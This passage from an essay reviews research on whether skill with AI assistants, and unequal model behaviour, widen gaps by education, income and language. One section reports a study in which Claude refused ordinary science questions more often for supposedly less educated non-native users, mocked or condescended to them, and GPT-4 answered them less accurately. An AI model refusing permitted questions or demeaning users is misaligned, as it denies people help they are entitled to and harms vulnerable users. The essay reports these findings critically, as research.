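Neither loss measures the difference between skilled and unskilled users. If a third of participants identify a relevant condition, that average could mean that everyone had a one-in-three chance and skill made no difference, or that a third of people always succeed and the rest never do, in which case skill may decide everything. Each participant also completed at most two scenarios, too few to tell a skilled person from a lucky one.

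Bean and colleagues asked participants about their education, English, internet use, medical expertise and experience with language models. They tested these as possible confounders in the supplement, but they draw no conclusion in the article about which people did better. They have released the conversations, so other researchers could look for such differences directly.

*MedRoundsQA* (2026) kept the clinical facts of each case fixed while varying a simulated patient's schooling, fluency, occupation and mood. All the models diagnosed markedly better as the patient's education rose. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Jin and colleagues, in which rewording medical questions changed accuracy by at most one point. The results probably differ because Jin and colleagues put the whole case into one message, whereas a model in a consultation has to ask the patient for the details. One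 low-literacy patient talked about eating too much salt, and the model suggested vague stomach complaints. The high-literacy version of the same patient began with rapid weight gain and swelling, which led the model to ask the key question. It is uncertain how far this applies to real patients, since Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients were poor predictors of real ones.

All three models in the trial are old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated it yet with real participants and current models. A newer assistant might ask when the headache started, which would recover part of the first loss. It is less clear whether it would help people choose among its suggestions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure that real users would benefit. The same doubt applies outside medicine. *ChatBench* collected 7,336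 conversations in which people used a model to answer questions from a standard test of general knowledge, and found that the model's accuracy without a user did not predict its accuracy with one.

There is some evidence that a different design can reduce the loss. In the self-triage trial, people who consulted ChatGPT chose the right level of care about 54 per cent of the time, almost the same as before they used it, while people who used the symptom-checking app Ada improved from 53 to 65 per cent. Apps of this kind ask the patient a series of questions, so the patient doesn't have to know which symptoms to mention. Ada also differs from ChatGPT in other ways, including how it presents its advice, so the questions may not explain all of the improvement.

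### Do experienced users succeed more often?

Usage logs cover far more people than any trial, and the tasks in them are real. In the *Learning curves* edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, using conversations from one week in February 2026. The longer-standing users had a success rate 10 per cent higher in relative terms, a difference of about 5 percentage points.

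Experienced users might do better because they bring easier tasks. When the researchers compared only conversations with the same narrow kind of request, such as valuing a particular company, the difference fell to about 3 points. It rose to about 4 when they also controlled for the user's country, the model and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use. Task choice therefore seems to explain some of the difference but not most of it.

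How much the 4 points mean depends on how well Claude judged whether conversations had succeeded. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) introduced the measure in January. Claude reads an anonymised conversation and assesses whether the task was completed. The researchers compared these assessments with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations in which users had left feedback. They found that asking Claude a simple question worked better than asking an elaborate one, and they describe the resulting measures as right in direction but not exact.

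Claude can assess only what is in the conversation. In Colin's case it would find a request for a letter about damp and a fluent letter in reply, and it might reasonably record a success. If newer users leave out more of what they need, the measure overstates their success and the true difference is larger than 4 points. The measure could also understate newer users' success, because experienced users go back and forth with Claude more often. A conversation that ends with a tested, corrected answer contains clearer signs of success than one that ends after a single reply, even when both answers are equally good.

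Self-selection is the more serious problem. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may be more technical, and that its data exclude people who signed up a year ago and have since left. These departures could produce the whole difference even if nobody learned anything. For example, if half of 100 new users succeed in 80 per cent of their conversations and the other half in 60 per cent, the average is 70 per cent. If half of the less successful group leaves within six months, the remaining 75 users will average 73.3 per cent. That gap of 3.3 points is about what Anthropic found, and none of its controls would remove it.

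To distinguish learning from selection, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from the day they signed up. It says it will be able to separate the two more cleanly over time. If people do learn, that would support premise 2 and suggest that ordinary practice builds the skill. One reason to doubt this is that in the vibe-coding experiment in Zurich, the students who used language models most built slightly worse applications.

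### Sophisticated prompts and sophisticated replies

Appel and colleagues also had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a person would need to understand each prompt and each reply. The averages for prompts and replies correlated at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states. The researchers took this as a sign that how people prompt determines how effective Claude can be, and that countries with more educated populations may be better placed to benefit.

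However, these correlations compare places. If users in one country mostly ask about contract law and users in another mostly ask for recipes, both the prompts and the replies will be harder to read in the first country, even if Claude doesn't adjust to how users write. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic broke the figures down by what Claude was producing and reported a correlation of 0.87 across conversations. Subject matter clearly has a large effect there too, since requests for academic papers needed more than 16 years of schooling to understand and requests for recipes fewer than ten.

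In the June figures, Claude's replies required about one more year of schooling than the prompts, so Claude did not simply match its users' level. A correlation cannot show this gap. It was largest when people described something for Claude to build, at 2.6 years for images and 1.9 for games, and it nearly vanished for emails and blog posts. Anthropic suggests that some of the gap reflects terse, informal prompts that receive polished prose.

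Reading level is a poor measure of quality. A good reply to a frightened patient who left school at fifteen uses short words, and a more sophisticated reply may be worse if it requires more schooling than the patient has. Matching the user's level may be a courtesy. It would be unfair if people who wrote plainly also received less substance, such as fewer warnings or a weaker argument to put to a landlord, but reading level can't show whether a plainly worded reply lacks substance.

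The success rates in the January report are a more relevant measure, and they did not rise with prompt sophistication. Claude judged itself successful in 70 per cent of conversations on tasks that needed less than a high-school education and 66 per cent of those at college level. Countries with more sophisticated prompts had lower success rates. American states with more sophisticated prompts had higher ones, but the relationship was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for other factors. Appel and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that educated populations may attempt harder tasks. Because people chose their own tasks, the comparison cannot settle premise 2.

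### Failures that nobody mentions

The problem with Colin's letter, that the conversation looks fine, is common enough that researchers have tried to count such cases. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) distinguish visible failures, in which the user gives some sign that the answer is wrong, from *invisible failures*, in which the conversation misses what the user needed but the user doesn't object. They describe several types of invisible failure. In a "silent mismatch", the assistant competently answers a different question from the one the user meant. In a "confidence trap", it confidently states something false and the user believes it. In a "walkaway", the user leaves without getting what they came for and doesn't complain.

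Potts and Sudhof drew about 27,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of transcripts from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them anonymously. The conversations took place between May 2023 and July 2025, with models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers used a language model to rate how fluently the user worked with the AI in each conversation, on a four-step scale, and how complex the task was. They used other models to check for signs of failure. For most of the analysis, they excluded two large batches of unusual conversations, one of which followed a viral recipe for image prompts, leaving about 21,000.

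| | Most fluent conversations | Least fluent conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Conversations with any failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of those failures that were invisible | 22% | 86% |
| Invisible failures as a share of all conversations | 14% | 21% |

The last row, which is the product of the two above it, shows that the groups are much closer together than the third row suggests. Invisible failures were only about six percentage points more common in the least fluent conversations, and most of those conversations contained no detected failure.

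In the first rows, the people who are best at using AI seem to fail most. Potts and Sudhof's explanation is that fluent users attempt harder tasks and tend to object when something goes wrong. But some of the pattern may come from the method, because the models inferred fluency and failure from the same conversations. The fluency rating rewarded refining a request over several turns and questioning answers, which are both easier to do when an answer has fallen short. If Ruth asks how long to boil an egg, gets the right answer and leaves, her conversation will probably rate as minimally fluent and successful. If she then spends an hour correcting a spreadsheet formula, that conversation will rate as highly fluent and contain a failure, even though she is equally skilled in both.

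The ratings therefore describe conversations, although Potts and Sudhof mostly write about fluent users and novices. Fluency and visible failure are also linked partly by definition. A failure counts as visible because the user reacted to it, and reacting to poor answers also counts toward rating the conversation as fluent.

Potts and Sudhof tried to isolate the effect of fluency with a regression, a statistical model that predicted success from the fluency rating, task complexity, the number of turns and the number of fluent behaviours. With the other three factors held constant, greater fluency was associated with more success. This reverses the raw pattern, so the conclusion depends on whether the controls are appropriate, and the number of turns is a doubtful one. Conversations run long mainly because the user is improving a decent answer or because the assistant keeps getting it wrong.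 Among conversations of equal length, the first reason will be more common in the fluent ones, so fluency could appear to bring success even if it had no effect. However, the regression also counts any sign of failure as a failure, even if the user went on to repair it, which biases the result against fluent conversations.

A fairer test would rate a person's skill in some conversations and judge the results in that person's other conversations, preferably by a standard outside the transcript, such as whether the code runs. Until someone runs that test, the study is weak evidence for premise 2. It is better evidence that complaints can mislead developers about who needs help. If the labels are roughly right, a developer who counted only conversations in which the user reacted to a problem would find problems in about half of the most fluent conversations and in 3 or 4 per cent of the least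 fluent.

### Skill with AI as a separate ability

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) avoided the problem of self-chosen tasks by giving all participants the same task. They recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, and gave them three days to learn as much as they could about large language models, studying for at least three hours a day. They randomly assigned some students to use only the free version of ChatGPT and the rest to use textbooks, videos, classmates or anything else except a language model. Everyone then took the same exam.

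The ChatGPT group scored higher on average. Skill with AI predicted which students gained most, but grades (p = 0.59) and earlier knowledge of the subject (p = 0.2) did not. Anand and Idan define this skill as the ability to write precise prompts, check the answers and refine both, which covers most of specification skill and some of the judgment that goes with it. Students who knew little about the subject gained more from ChatGPT than the others, but only if they were skilled with AI.

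If this is right, it matters for the whole argument, because it means that skill with AI is not just academic ability. But the study is less convincing than it first appears. It is unclear how the researchers measured skill with AI. When they describe the survey, they list it among the things that students assessed for themselves, but in the results section they say that they inferred it from behaviour instead. If it was a self-rating, it may reflect confidence or enthusiasm as much as skill. The subject of the exam adds to the problem, because a student who uses ChatGPT well probably also knows something about how language models work.

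Such knowledge should help students in both groups, so it cannot by itself explain why skilled students gained more in one of them. But the comparison group had to give up ChatGPT, which would have hurt the students who normally studied with it most. Part of the apparent benefit of skill could be the harm of taking away a familiar tool. Twenty students also dropped out of the comparison group, compared with nine from the ChatGPT group, and the analysis covers only those who finished. Anand and Idan report a statistically significant interaction between skill and access to ChatGPT, but they give no estimate of its size, so the study doesn't show how much results differ. They found no significant effect of grades, but with so few students, that is not good evidence that grades made no difference.

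Anand and Idan also tried to help beginners in the ChatGPT group. Some received a concept map, a one-off guide to the essential topics and the order in which to study them. They averaged 0.45 on a scale from zero to one, compared with 0.38 for beginners without a map. Their scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.14 compared with 0.22. The map seemed to help students with little AI skill the most. Other beginners studied for an extra hour each day but gained nothing from it, averaging 0.37.

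The results for the map fall short of the usual threshold for significance (p between 0.05 and 0.10) and come from small groups, but they fit the evidence from the programmers and the patients. The map showed students what they could ask about but gave no advice on phrasing. A list of symptoms might have helped the participant with the gallstones scenario in much the same way.

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, measured people's ability to work with AI from their performance rather than their self-assessment. They analysed 667 people's answers to reasoning questions, some answered alone and some with GPT-4o or a small Llama model. They applied item response theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Its simplest form uses the same formula as the reward model in preference training, with the person's ability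 θ and the question's difficulty in place of the two answers' scores.

Riedl and Weidmann modeled each person as having two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with an AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which draws on their results, reports that separating the two improved the model's predictive score by 50.9, about five times the standard error. If an assistant raised everyone's performance by the same amount, κ would be θ plus a constant and would add no information. Some people therefore do better with an AI than their performance without one would suggest, and others do worse.

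The people who did well with AI tended to be good at inferring what someone else knows and thinks, which psychologists call theory of mind. This ability did not predict how well they did alone, so it is unlikely to be just a proxy for general intelligence. It helps with specification because users have to notice what the assistant doesn't know. For example, before Colin can give an assistant the date of his telephone call, he has to notice that it has no way of knowing he made one.

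Riedl and Weidmann's evidence comes closest to a good test of premise 2. The questions had right answers, and theory of mind was measured separately from the results it predicted. The finding is still a correlation, and reasoning questions include most of the facts needed to answer them, so the study may understate how much skill matters when only the user knows the circumstances. *Claims of emergence* also reports that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero got no benefit from AI. The estimate is −0.07, but the interval around it runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so it is compatible with a substantial gain or a substantial loss.

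Riedl and Weidmann also found that people who were weaker on their own gained most from the AI, so skill with AI need not add to an existing advantage. That skill isn't entirely fixed either. The quality of the AI's replies varied with how well a person was taking the AI's perspective at that moment, so some of the difference between two users may come from their moods. Ruth might send much the same sentence as Colin if she were writing to her landlord at midnight after a long shift.

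## Who has the skill: income, education and language

The argument about inequality depends on premise 3, that specification skill is more common among people who are already advantaged. People who are neither rich nor well educated can have it too. If the skill were spread evenly across incomes, assistants would still serve skilled people better, but those people would be no more likely to be rich than anyone else.

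### Gaps in news and web skills

Researchers worried about a similar problem when television was new. Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970), in *Mass media flow and differential growth in knowledge*, proposed the knowledge-gap hypothesis, which holds that as the media cover a topic more, better-educated people learn about it faster than others do, so the gap between them grows even if everyone learns something. Some of the evidence came from American opinion polls. Between 1949 and 1965, the share of people who expected humans to reach the Moon in the foreseeable future rose by about 25 percentage points among those with a grade-school education and by more than 60 among those who had been to college.

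One explanation was that educated people read more easily and already know more about most subjects, which makes new information easier to absorb. Both advantages should also help people write requests to an assistant. But a knowledge gap doesn't have to keep growing. Tichenor and colleagues thought that how heavily the media covered a subject might partly determine whether the gap closed, and the Moon landing presumably closed most of this one. Hwang and Jeong pooled 46 studies in 2009 and found that knowledge gaps had stayed roughly constant over time.

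Research on the internet divides inequality into three levels: access, skills and use, and outcomes, meaning what people gain. Ruth and Colin both have an assistant, so they are equal at the first level, but they differ at the second because they tell it different things. The third level is whether the landlord repairs the wall. Van Deursen and Helsper (2015), in *The Third-Level Digital Divide*, concluded that people of higher social status benefited more from the internet because they achieved more with it, not because they used it more. That doesn't prove they were more skilled. If two people find the same job advertisement equally quickly, the one with the better CV is still more likely to get the interview.

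To measure skill separately, researchers have to watch people do the same tasks. *Second-Level Digital Divide* (Hargittai, 2002) did this with 54 randomly chosen internet users from a suburban county in New Jersey. Hargittai asked them to find five things online: local cultural events, music they could listen to, tax forms, children's art, and a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion. She set no time limit and sat behind them without helping. Half found all five, and ten found three or fewer. Among those who found all five, the slowest took twelve times as long as the fastest.

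Age and experience predicted success, but gender did not. Success did not rise steadily with education. People without a college degree completed an average of 4.43 tasks, those with a bachelor's degree 3.78 and those with a graduate degree 4.45. The first group included several students, who were young and used the web a lot. When Hargittai excluded current students, the group's average fell to 4.13, still above the average for people with a bachelor's degree. Only eight people remained in that group, and they were several years younger than the graduates, so the study can't rule out an advantage from education. It also left out the county's poorest neighbourhoods. But it does show that skill can vary widely without closely following education.

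### Who uses AI, and how often

Surveys of AI use are much larger than Hargittai's study, but they mostly measure the first level and half of the second. The table gives American figures from four of these surveys.

| Measure | Less advantaged group | More advantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the household used AI in the past two months (June 2025) | 40.2%, income under $25,000 | 76.7%, income of $150,000 or more |
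| The same, by education | 29.6%, did not finish high school | 74.9%, bachelor's degree |
| Person uses chatbots (February 2026) | 41%, lower income | 66%, upper income |
| Worker uses AI for work at least monthly (summer 2026) | 30%, high-school graduates | 74%, graduate degree |
| Worker who uses AI on the job used it in the past week (March 2026) | 59%, high school or less | 75%, bachelor's degree or higher |

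The household figures come from a US Census Bureau survey and appear in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?*. The survey sampled about 30,000 households and is still experimental, according to the Bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026). *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) gives slightly different figures from the same survey: 77 per cent of the richest households use AI, and 42 per cent of the poorest. Bailey writes that AI use tracks income and education "almost perfectly". Use does rise with both, but many of the poorest households use AI and nearly a quarter of the richest don't.

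The question also covered everyone in the household, which probably exaggerates the difference between individuals. If each person had a 30 per cent chance of using AI, independently of the others, someone living alone would answer yes 30 per cent of the time, and someone in a household of three would answer yes 66 per cent of the time. Low-income households tend to be smaller, so part of the gap may come from counting more people in high-income households. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, asked 5,119 adults about their own use and found a gap of 25 points between income groups, though its income groups were also broader.

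Six in ten people who don't use chatbots told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, and fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how. The assisted gap compares people who all use the same assistant, so it excludes non-users. The last row of the table is more relevant to that gap because it covers only people who already use AI at work. The difference by education is much smaller in that row, which comes from the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), than in the other rows.

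Men and women differ more in how often they use AI than in whether they have used it, so it is important to separate the two. Gottfried and colleagues found that 50 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women used chatbots, but 27 per cent of men used them daily, compared with 20 per cent of women. Men were also more likely to call themselves very or extremely confident with chatbots (22 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of women). Among people who used AI at work, the Census Bureau found a wider gap, with 30 per cent of men and 17 per cent of women using it every day. None of this establishes that men are better at using AI, since confidence and frequent use are not the same as skill.

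Figures for frequent use also vary between surveys and go out of date quickly. About a quarter of adults told Pew in February 2026 that they used chatbots daily. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos that found only 8 per cent used AI at least six days a week in March and 19 per cent did by August. Frequent use is unlikely to have fallen so far between February and March, so the two surveys must differ in their questions or samples.

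A Northeastern University survey makes it possible to estimate how much of the difference in benefits comes from use alone. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59 per cent of workers with a graduate degree use AI at least monthly and say it saves them an hour or more a week, compared with 20 per cent of high-school graduates. Dividing these figures by the share of each group that uses AI at all gives the rate among users, which is about 80 per cent for workers with a graduate degree and 67 per cent for high-school graduates.

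High-school graduates are 39 points less likely than people with graduate degrees to save time with AI, mostly because fewer of them use it. If they were as likely to use AI as people with graduate degrees, but users still benefited at the present rate, about 49 per cent of them (0.74 × 0.67) would save time, which would remove 29 points of the gap. If the same number used AI as now, but those users benefited as often as users with graduate degrees, 24 per cent (0.30 × 0.80) would save time, which would remove only 4 points.

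Even the education gap, 80 per cent against 67, may have little to do with skill. A lawyer has more documents to summarise than a roofer, and may use AI more often. The figures are also workers' own estimates of time saved, from an online panel that was not a random sample. Among AI users, 83 per cent of those with formal training from their employer reported saving time, against 67 per cent of those without it, a slightly wider gap than the one by education. However, employers may choose to train the people whose jobs suit AI best.

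### How requests differ by social class

Reading what people write is a more direct way to look for differences in skill. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 native English speakers, mostly in Britain and the United States. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, which the researchers divided into lower, middle and upper class. Together they also supplied 6,482 recent requests they had made to chatbots.

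Lower-class participants wrote longer requests, averaging 27.0 words compared with 18.4 for the upper class. Their language was slightly more concrete, scoring 2.66 on a five-point scale compared with 2.57. The groups did not differ significantly in their use of jargon or in how often they wrote "hello" and "thank you", although according to the abstract people of lower status write these more often.

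Bassignana and colleagues suggest that upper-class participants wrote less because a wider vocabulary let them say the same thing in fewer words, though they found no significant difference in vocabulary diversity. Writing less isn't obviously an advantage, because the most common mistake is to leave something out. One upper-class participant asked "when should I buy a house", which nobody could answer well without knowing the person's savings, income and city. A lower-class participant asked for the best way to reduce their debt, without saying how much they owed or at what interest rate. The person with debts may have more to lose from a generic answer.

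The classes differed more clearly in what they used chatbots for. Middle- and upper-class participants used them more for writing, coding and analysing data, while lower-class participants used them more for brainstorming, general knowledge and casual conversation. Specification skill matters more for some of these uses than for others. An assistant can answer which country celebrates New Year first from the question alone, but to write a report for a manager it needs facts that only the employee has. People who mostly ask general questions therefore lose little by specifying badly, though they may also gain less from the assistant.

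Bassignana and colleagues warn that people who use simpler and more concrete language may get worse results, but they did not measure the quality of the answers. The effect is possible, but rewording medical questions in the style of people with low literacy made very little difference to a recent model's accuracy, and a difference of 0.09 on a scale of concreteness is unlikely to matter more. The study is also limited because its participants were online survey workers, who probably used AI more than most people and may have made up some of the requests.

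The researchers also trained a simple program to guess a writer's class from the words in a request. It guessed poorly, scoring 39 out of 100 on a measure that weights the three classes equally, but always guessing the most common class would have scored only 25. A large language model can presumably pick up more clues than a program that counts words. An assistant might therefore treat people differently because of who they seem to be, even when their requests are equally good.

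### Worse answers to the same question

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether a user's education, command of English and country affect the answers of GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small Llama 3 model. They used 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. They put a short biography of the supposed user before each question, varying those three traits, and also asked every question without a biography as a control.

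On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. On the science questions, Claude did worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's decline was small and not significant. Accuracy fell most when the biography described a non-native speaker with little education. Country mattered less for highly educated users. Claude did worse for those from Iran, but better for both Chinese users and an American man than with no biography.

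Claude refused to answer almost 11 per cent of the time for less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 per cent in the control. Refusals counted against accuracy, so some of Claude's apparent errors were refusals. It told one user that a question seemed outside "your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44 per cent of Claude's responses to less educated users and in under 1 per cent of those to highly educated ones. Some replies imitated broken English, which suggests that the model was playing the person in the biography instead of answering them. GPT-4 almost never refused, so its lower accuracy on misconceptions came from wrong answers.

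Preference training may have contributed. Raters who know little about a subject tend to reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem to know less. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest both this and bias in the training text as possible explanations, but their experiment doesn't test either.

The biographies limit how far the results apply to real conversations. A language model wrote many of them, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, but assistants that remember earlier conversations may collect much the same information from those.

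The models are also more than two years old, so the size of the effect may be very different now. There is some indirect evidence from a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, which didn't do clearly worse with the low-literacy wording in the experiment that reworded medical questions. A model that gave worse answers to people who sounded uneducated should have. But that experiment had no biographies, and a model might react more to being told that someone left school early than to simple vocabulary.

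Dialect and spelling are harder to study because they can affect an answer in two ways. A misspelt word may be hard to interpret, which is a problem of wording, or it may lead the model to treat the writer as less educated. Bassignana and colleagues cite earlier findings that language systems perform differently depending on a speaker's native language, race and social class. Researchers could distinguish the two effects by comparing a misspelt request with a correctly spelt one accompanied by a biography of the same person.

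This is unequal treatment rather than unequal specification. In the biography experiment, every user supplied the same complete question, and the right answer to a science question doesn't depend on who asks it. Let *Q*(*s*, *u*) be the expected quality of an answer, where *s* is the specification and *u* is the kind of person the user appears to be. If Ruth is user 1 and Colin is user 2, the difference between their results is:

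Q(s₁, u₁) − Q(s₂, u₂) = [Q(s₁, u₁) − Q(s₂, u₁)] + [Q(s₂, u₁) − Q(s₂, u₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of Ruth's better specification, and the second is what Colin loses because of who he appears to be. Both contain Q(s₂, u₁), the answer Colin's request would get if it seemed to come from someone like Ruth. Usage data never include that answer, because the wording of a request also gives clues about its writer. An experiment can produce it by changing the writer's biography and keeping the question the same.

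The two effects may need different remedies. If Colin learned to state every relevant fact, he would close the gap caused by missing information, but not the gap caused by how the assistant responds to signs of his education. He might even widen the second gap, because telling the assistant that he left school at fifteen and wants plain language gives it a useful instruction but also a clue about his education.

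### How closely the skill follows advantage

AI use is clearly more common among advantaged people, but that doesn't show that they are more skilled at it. Anthropic found that people who have used Claude for six months or more succeed more often than newer users. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* calls this a skills gap "hardening into a class gap", but Anthropic didn't compare rich users with poor ones. The finding bears on class only if richer people have used Claude for longer and if using it makes people better at it. The second condition is uncertain because less successful users may have stopped using Claude.

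Families could still pass the skill on. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026), a RAND survey of about 1,000 American parents and 1,800 teenagers, found that higher-income parents use AI more and encourage their children to use it more. Something similar seems to have happened with the web. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly, Hargittai later found that first-year college students' web skills were correlated with their parents' education, even though these students had all grown up with the internet.

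Other evidence weakens the link. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025), daily personal use of AI was similar across education levels, but graduates were more likely to use it regularly at work. If practice builds skill, people without degrees may be getting a fair amount of practice at home. The findings on grades and theory of mind also suggest, though not conclusively, that skill with AI is partly separate from academic ability.

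Some of the four abilities are probably more closely tied to advantage than others. Education should help most with knowing which facts matter in law, medicine and finance, where people learn the relevant distinctions through long training or from friends who have had it. It helps much less elsewhere. A plumber can describe a failing boiler to an assistant better than a barrister can, and a mother who has managed her son's epilepsy for ten years knows which details of a seizure to report. But in the subjects where education helps most, people can lose their home or their health because of a bad letter or a missed symptom, so even a weak overall link between education and this ability could matter a good deal.

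Premise 3 is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it looks from the figures on AI use. None of these studies measured specification skill and income in the same people. There is even less evidence about language, since *The AI Gap* included only native English speakers and the vibe-coding experiment included only people with advanced English. Hargittai's method would suit both questions. Researchers could give a random sample of adults the same assistant and the same tasks, have some write in their first language and others in English, and compare how much of the necessary information each person gave the assistant.

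## Whether unequal results widen or narrow existing gaps

Premise 4 is that the assisted gap exceeds the baseline gap. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Argentina that tested almost exactly that. Between September and November 2025, the researchers gave 1,174 adults the same office problem. Each received an email from an imaginary boss at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliances store. The boss asked three questions about what was going wrong and wanted a solution, and an attached report contained all the information needed to reply. The researchers randomly gave some participants an assistant built on GPT-4.1 and told the rest to work alone.

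The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further course, while the more educated group had completed more than half of one. The scores below are in standard deviations, where zero is the average score for less educated people without the assistant.

| | Less educated | More educated | Lead of the more educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
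| With the assistant | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Gain | 1.242 | 0.834 | |

More educated participants still did better with the assistant, but their lead shrank by three quarters because they gained less than the less educated participants. The remaining lead could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Less educated participants with the assistant scored far higher than more educated participants without it.

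This is a clear counterexample to premise 4 as a general claim, though the baseline is somewhat artificial. People in the comparison group were told not to consult anyone or anything, but at work they might search the web or ask a colleague. If more educated people have better-informed colleagues, the ordinary baseline gap is larger than 0.548. About 13 per cent of the comparison group seem to have used AI despite the instructions, so the experiment probably understates the gains somewhat.

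The assistant narrowed the gap in results more clearly than the gap in understanding. To test understanding, everyone later answered questions about the problem without AI. More educated people led by 0.300 standard deviations among those who had worked alone and by 0.200 among those who had been offered the assistant, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How the two groups used the assistant

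Cruces and colleagues also had a language model classify the conversations of the 471 people who used the assistant. The two groups used it about equally, each sending nearly three messages on average and asking for help with about 61 per cent of the task. They differed more in how they asked and in what they did with the answer.

| | Less educated | More educated |
|---|---|---|
| First message was highly specific | 28.8% | 35.5% |
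| Spread the request over several planned steps | 14.1% | 21.6% |
| Pasted the assistant's text in full | 70.2% | 60.1% |

This is some of the most direct evidence for premise 3, that specification skill is more common among advantaged people. But the differences are small, the first is not statistically significant, and they explain little of the result. People whose first message was highly specific scored 0.577 standard deviations higher than other people, holding constant whether they planned their requests in steps and refined them. Multiplying that figure by the 6.7-point difference between the groups gives about 0.04. Doing the same for planning and refining brings the total to about 0.06, a little under half of the remaining lead. Even that may be too high, because people who write specific messages may also be better at solving business problems.

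Under this design, skill at specifying a goal could make little difference. According to Cruces and colleagues, the assistant already had the report when the conversation began, so nobody could get a bad answer by forgetting to mention a figure from it. The boss's email set out the goal. Colin, by contrast, has to tell his assistant everything about the damp.

### Other gaps that narrowed

Several earlier studies, summarised by Cruces and colleagues, found the same pattern within a single occupation. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30 to 34 per cent, while the most experienced hardly changed. Noy and Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks and found that ChatGPT raised quality by 0.45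 standard deviations and cut the time taken by 0.83, with larger gains for initially weaker writers.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants on tasks that AI does well. Quality rose by 43 per cent for those who had scored in the lower half beforehand and 17 per cent for those in the upper half. The gap in points between the two halves probably narrowed. Because the lower half started from less, its larger percentage gain could have been fewer points, but only if the upper half had started with scores more than two and a half times as high (0.43 / 0.17), which is unlikely among consultants at one firm.

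Weaker writers also gained more when students wrote one essay with AI and one without. There was no sign that the stronger writers used AI in more sophisticated ways.

### Where the gap widened

In the Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser, the adviser raised successful owners' results by an estimated 15 per cent and lowered struggling owners' results by an estimated 10 per cent. If both estimates are right, the ratio of successful owners' results to struggling owners' results grew by about 28 per cent (1.15 / 0.90). The comparison group received a business training guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used.

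Otis and colleagues tested whether struggling owners had asked worse questions. Among owners with access to the adviser, 88 per cent of the weaker performers and 84 per cent of the stronger ones used it at least once. Both groups asked about similar subjects in messages of similar length. The researchers also trained a program to predict from an owner's messages which group the owner belonged to. It was right 49.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than always guessing the larger group. It did no better when given the adviser's replies.

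One group may still have specified its problems better than the other. Two messages about falling sales can be alike in subject and length even though only one mentions that a competitor has opened across the road. But that extra fact should usually have led to different advice, and the program found no general difference in the advice either.

The average owner received about two dozen suggestions, and weaker and stronger performers responded differently. Among weaker performers, 39 per cent of those without the adviser reported advertising or cutting prices, and the share was 11.8 percentage points higher among those with it. Stronger performers described changes more specific to their businesses. The owner of a cybercafe began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner introduced a popular detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers. Cutting prices can be good advice,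 but a shop that cuts them without selling more will earn less.

University debaters are a second case. In *When GenAI increases inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2024) ran a competition for 142 students at two Spanish universities in spring 2023. The students debated policies such as rent control one-on-one, with assigned topics and sides. After a first round without AI, half received 20 minutes of ChatGPT training and could use it to prepare, while the others could use only the ordinary internet. Three experienced judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored each recording.

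ChatGPT made no significant difference on average. Students with merit scholarships scored 11.8 per cent higher with it, and other students 1.5 per cent higher, but only about 21 students had scholarships, and only nine of those had ChatGPT. A better comparison divides students by their first-round scores. With ChatGPT, the top half gained 2.36 points out of 50, about half a standard deviation, and the bottom half gained nothing.

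With ChatGPT, scholarship students improved in four of the five categories the judges marked, including the credibility of their evidence and their rebuttals. The other students improved significantly only in clarity. Roldán-Monés suggests that stronger students were better at getting useful information out of ChatGPT and at using it, but the experiment cannot separate these skills because the judges marked only the speeches.

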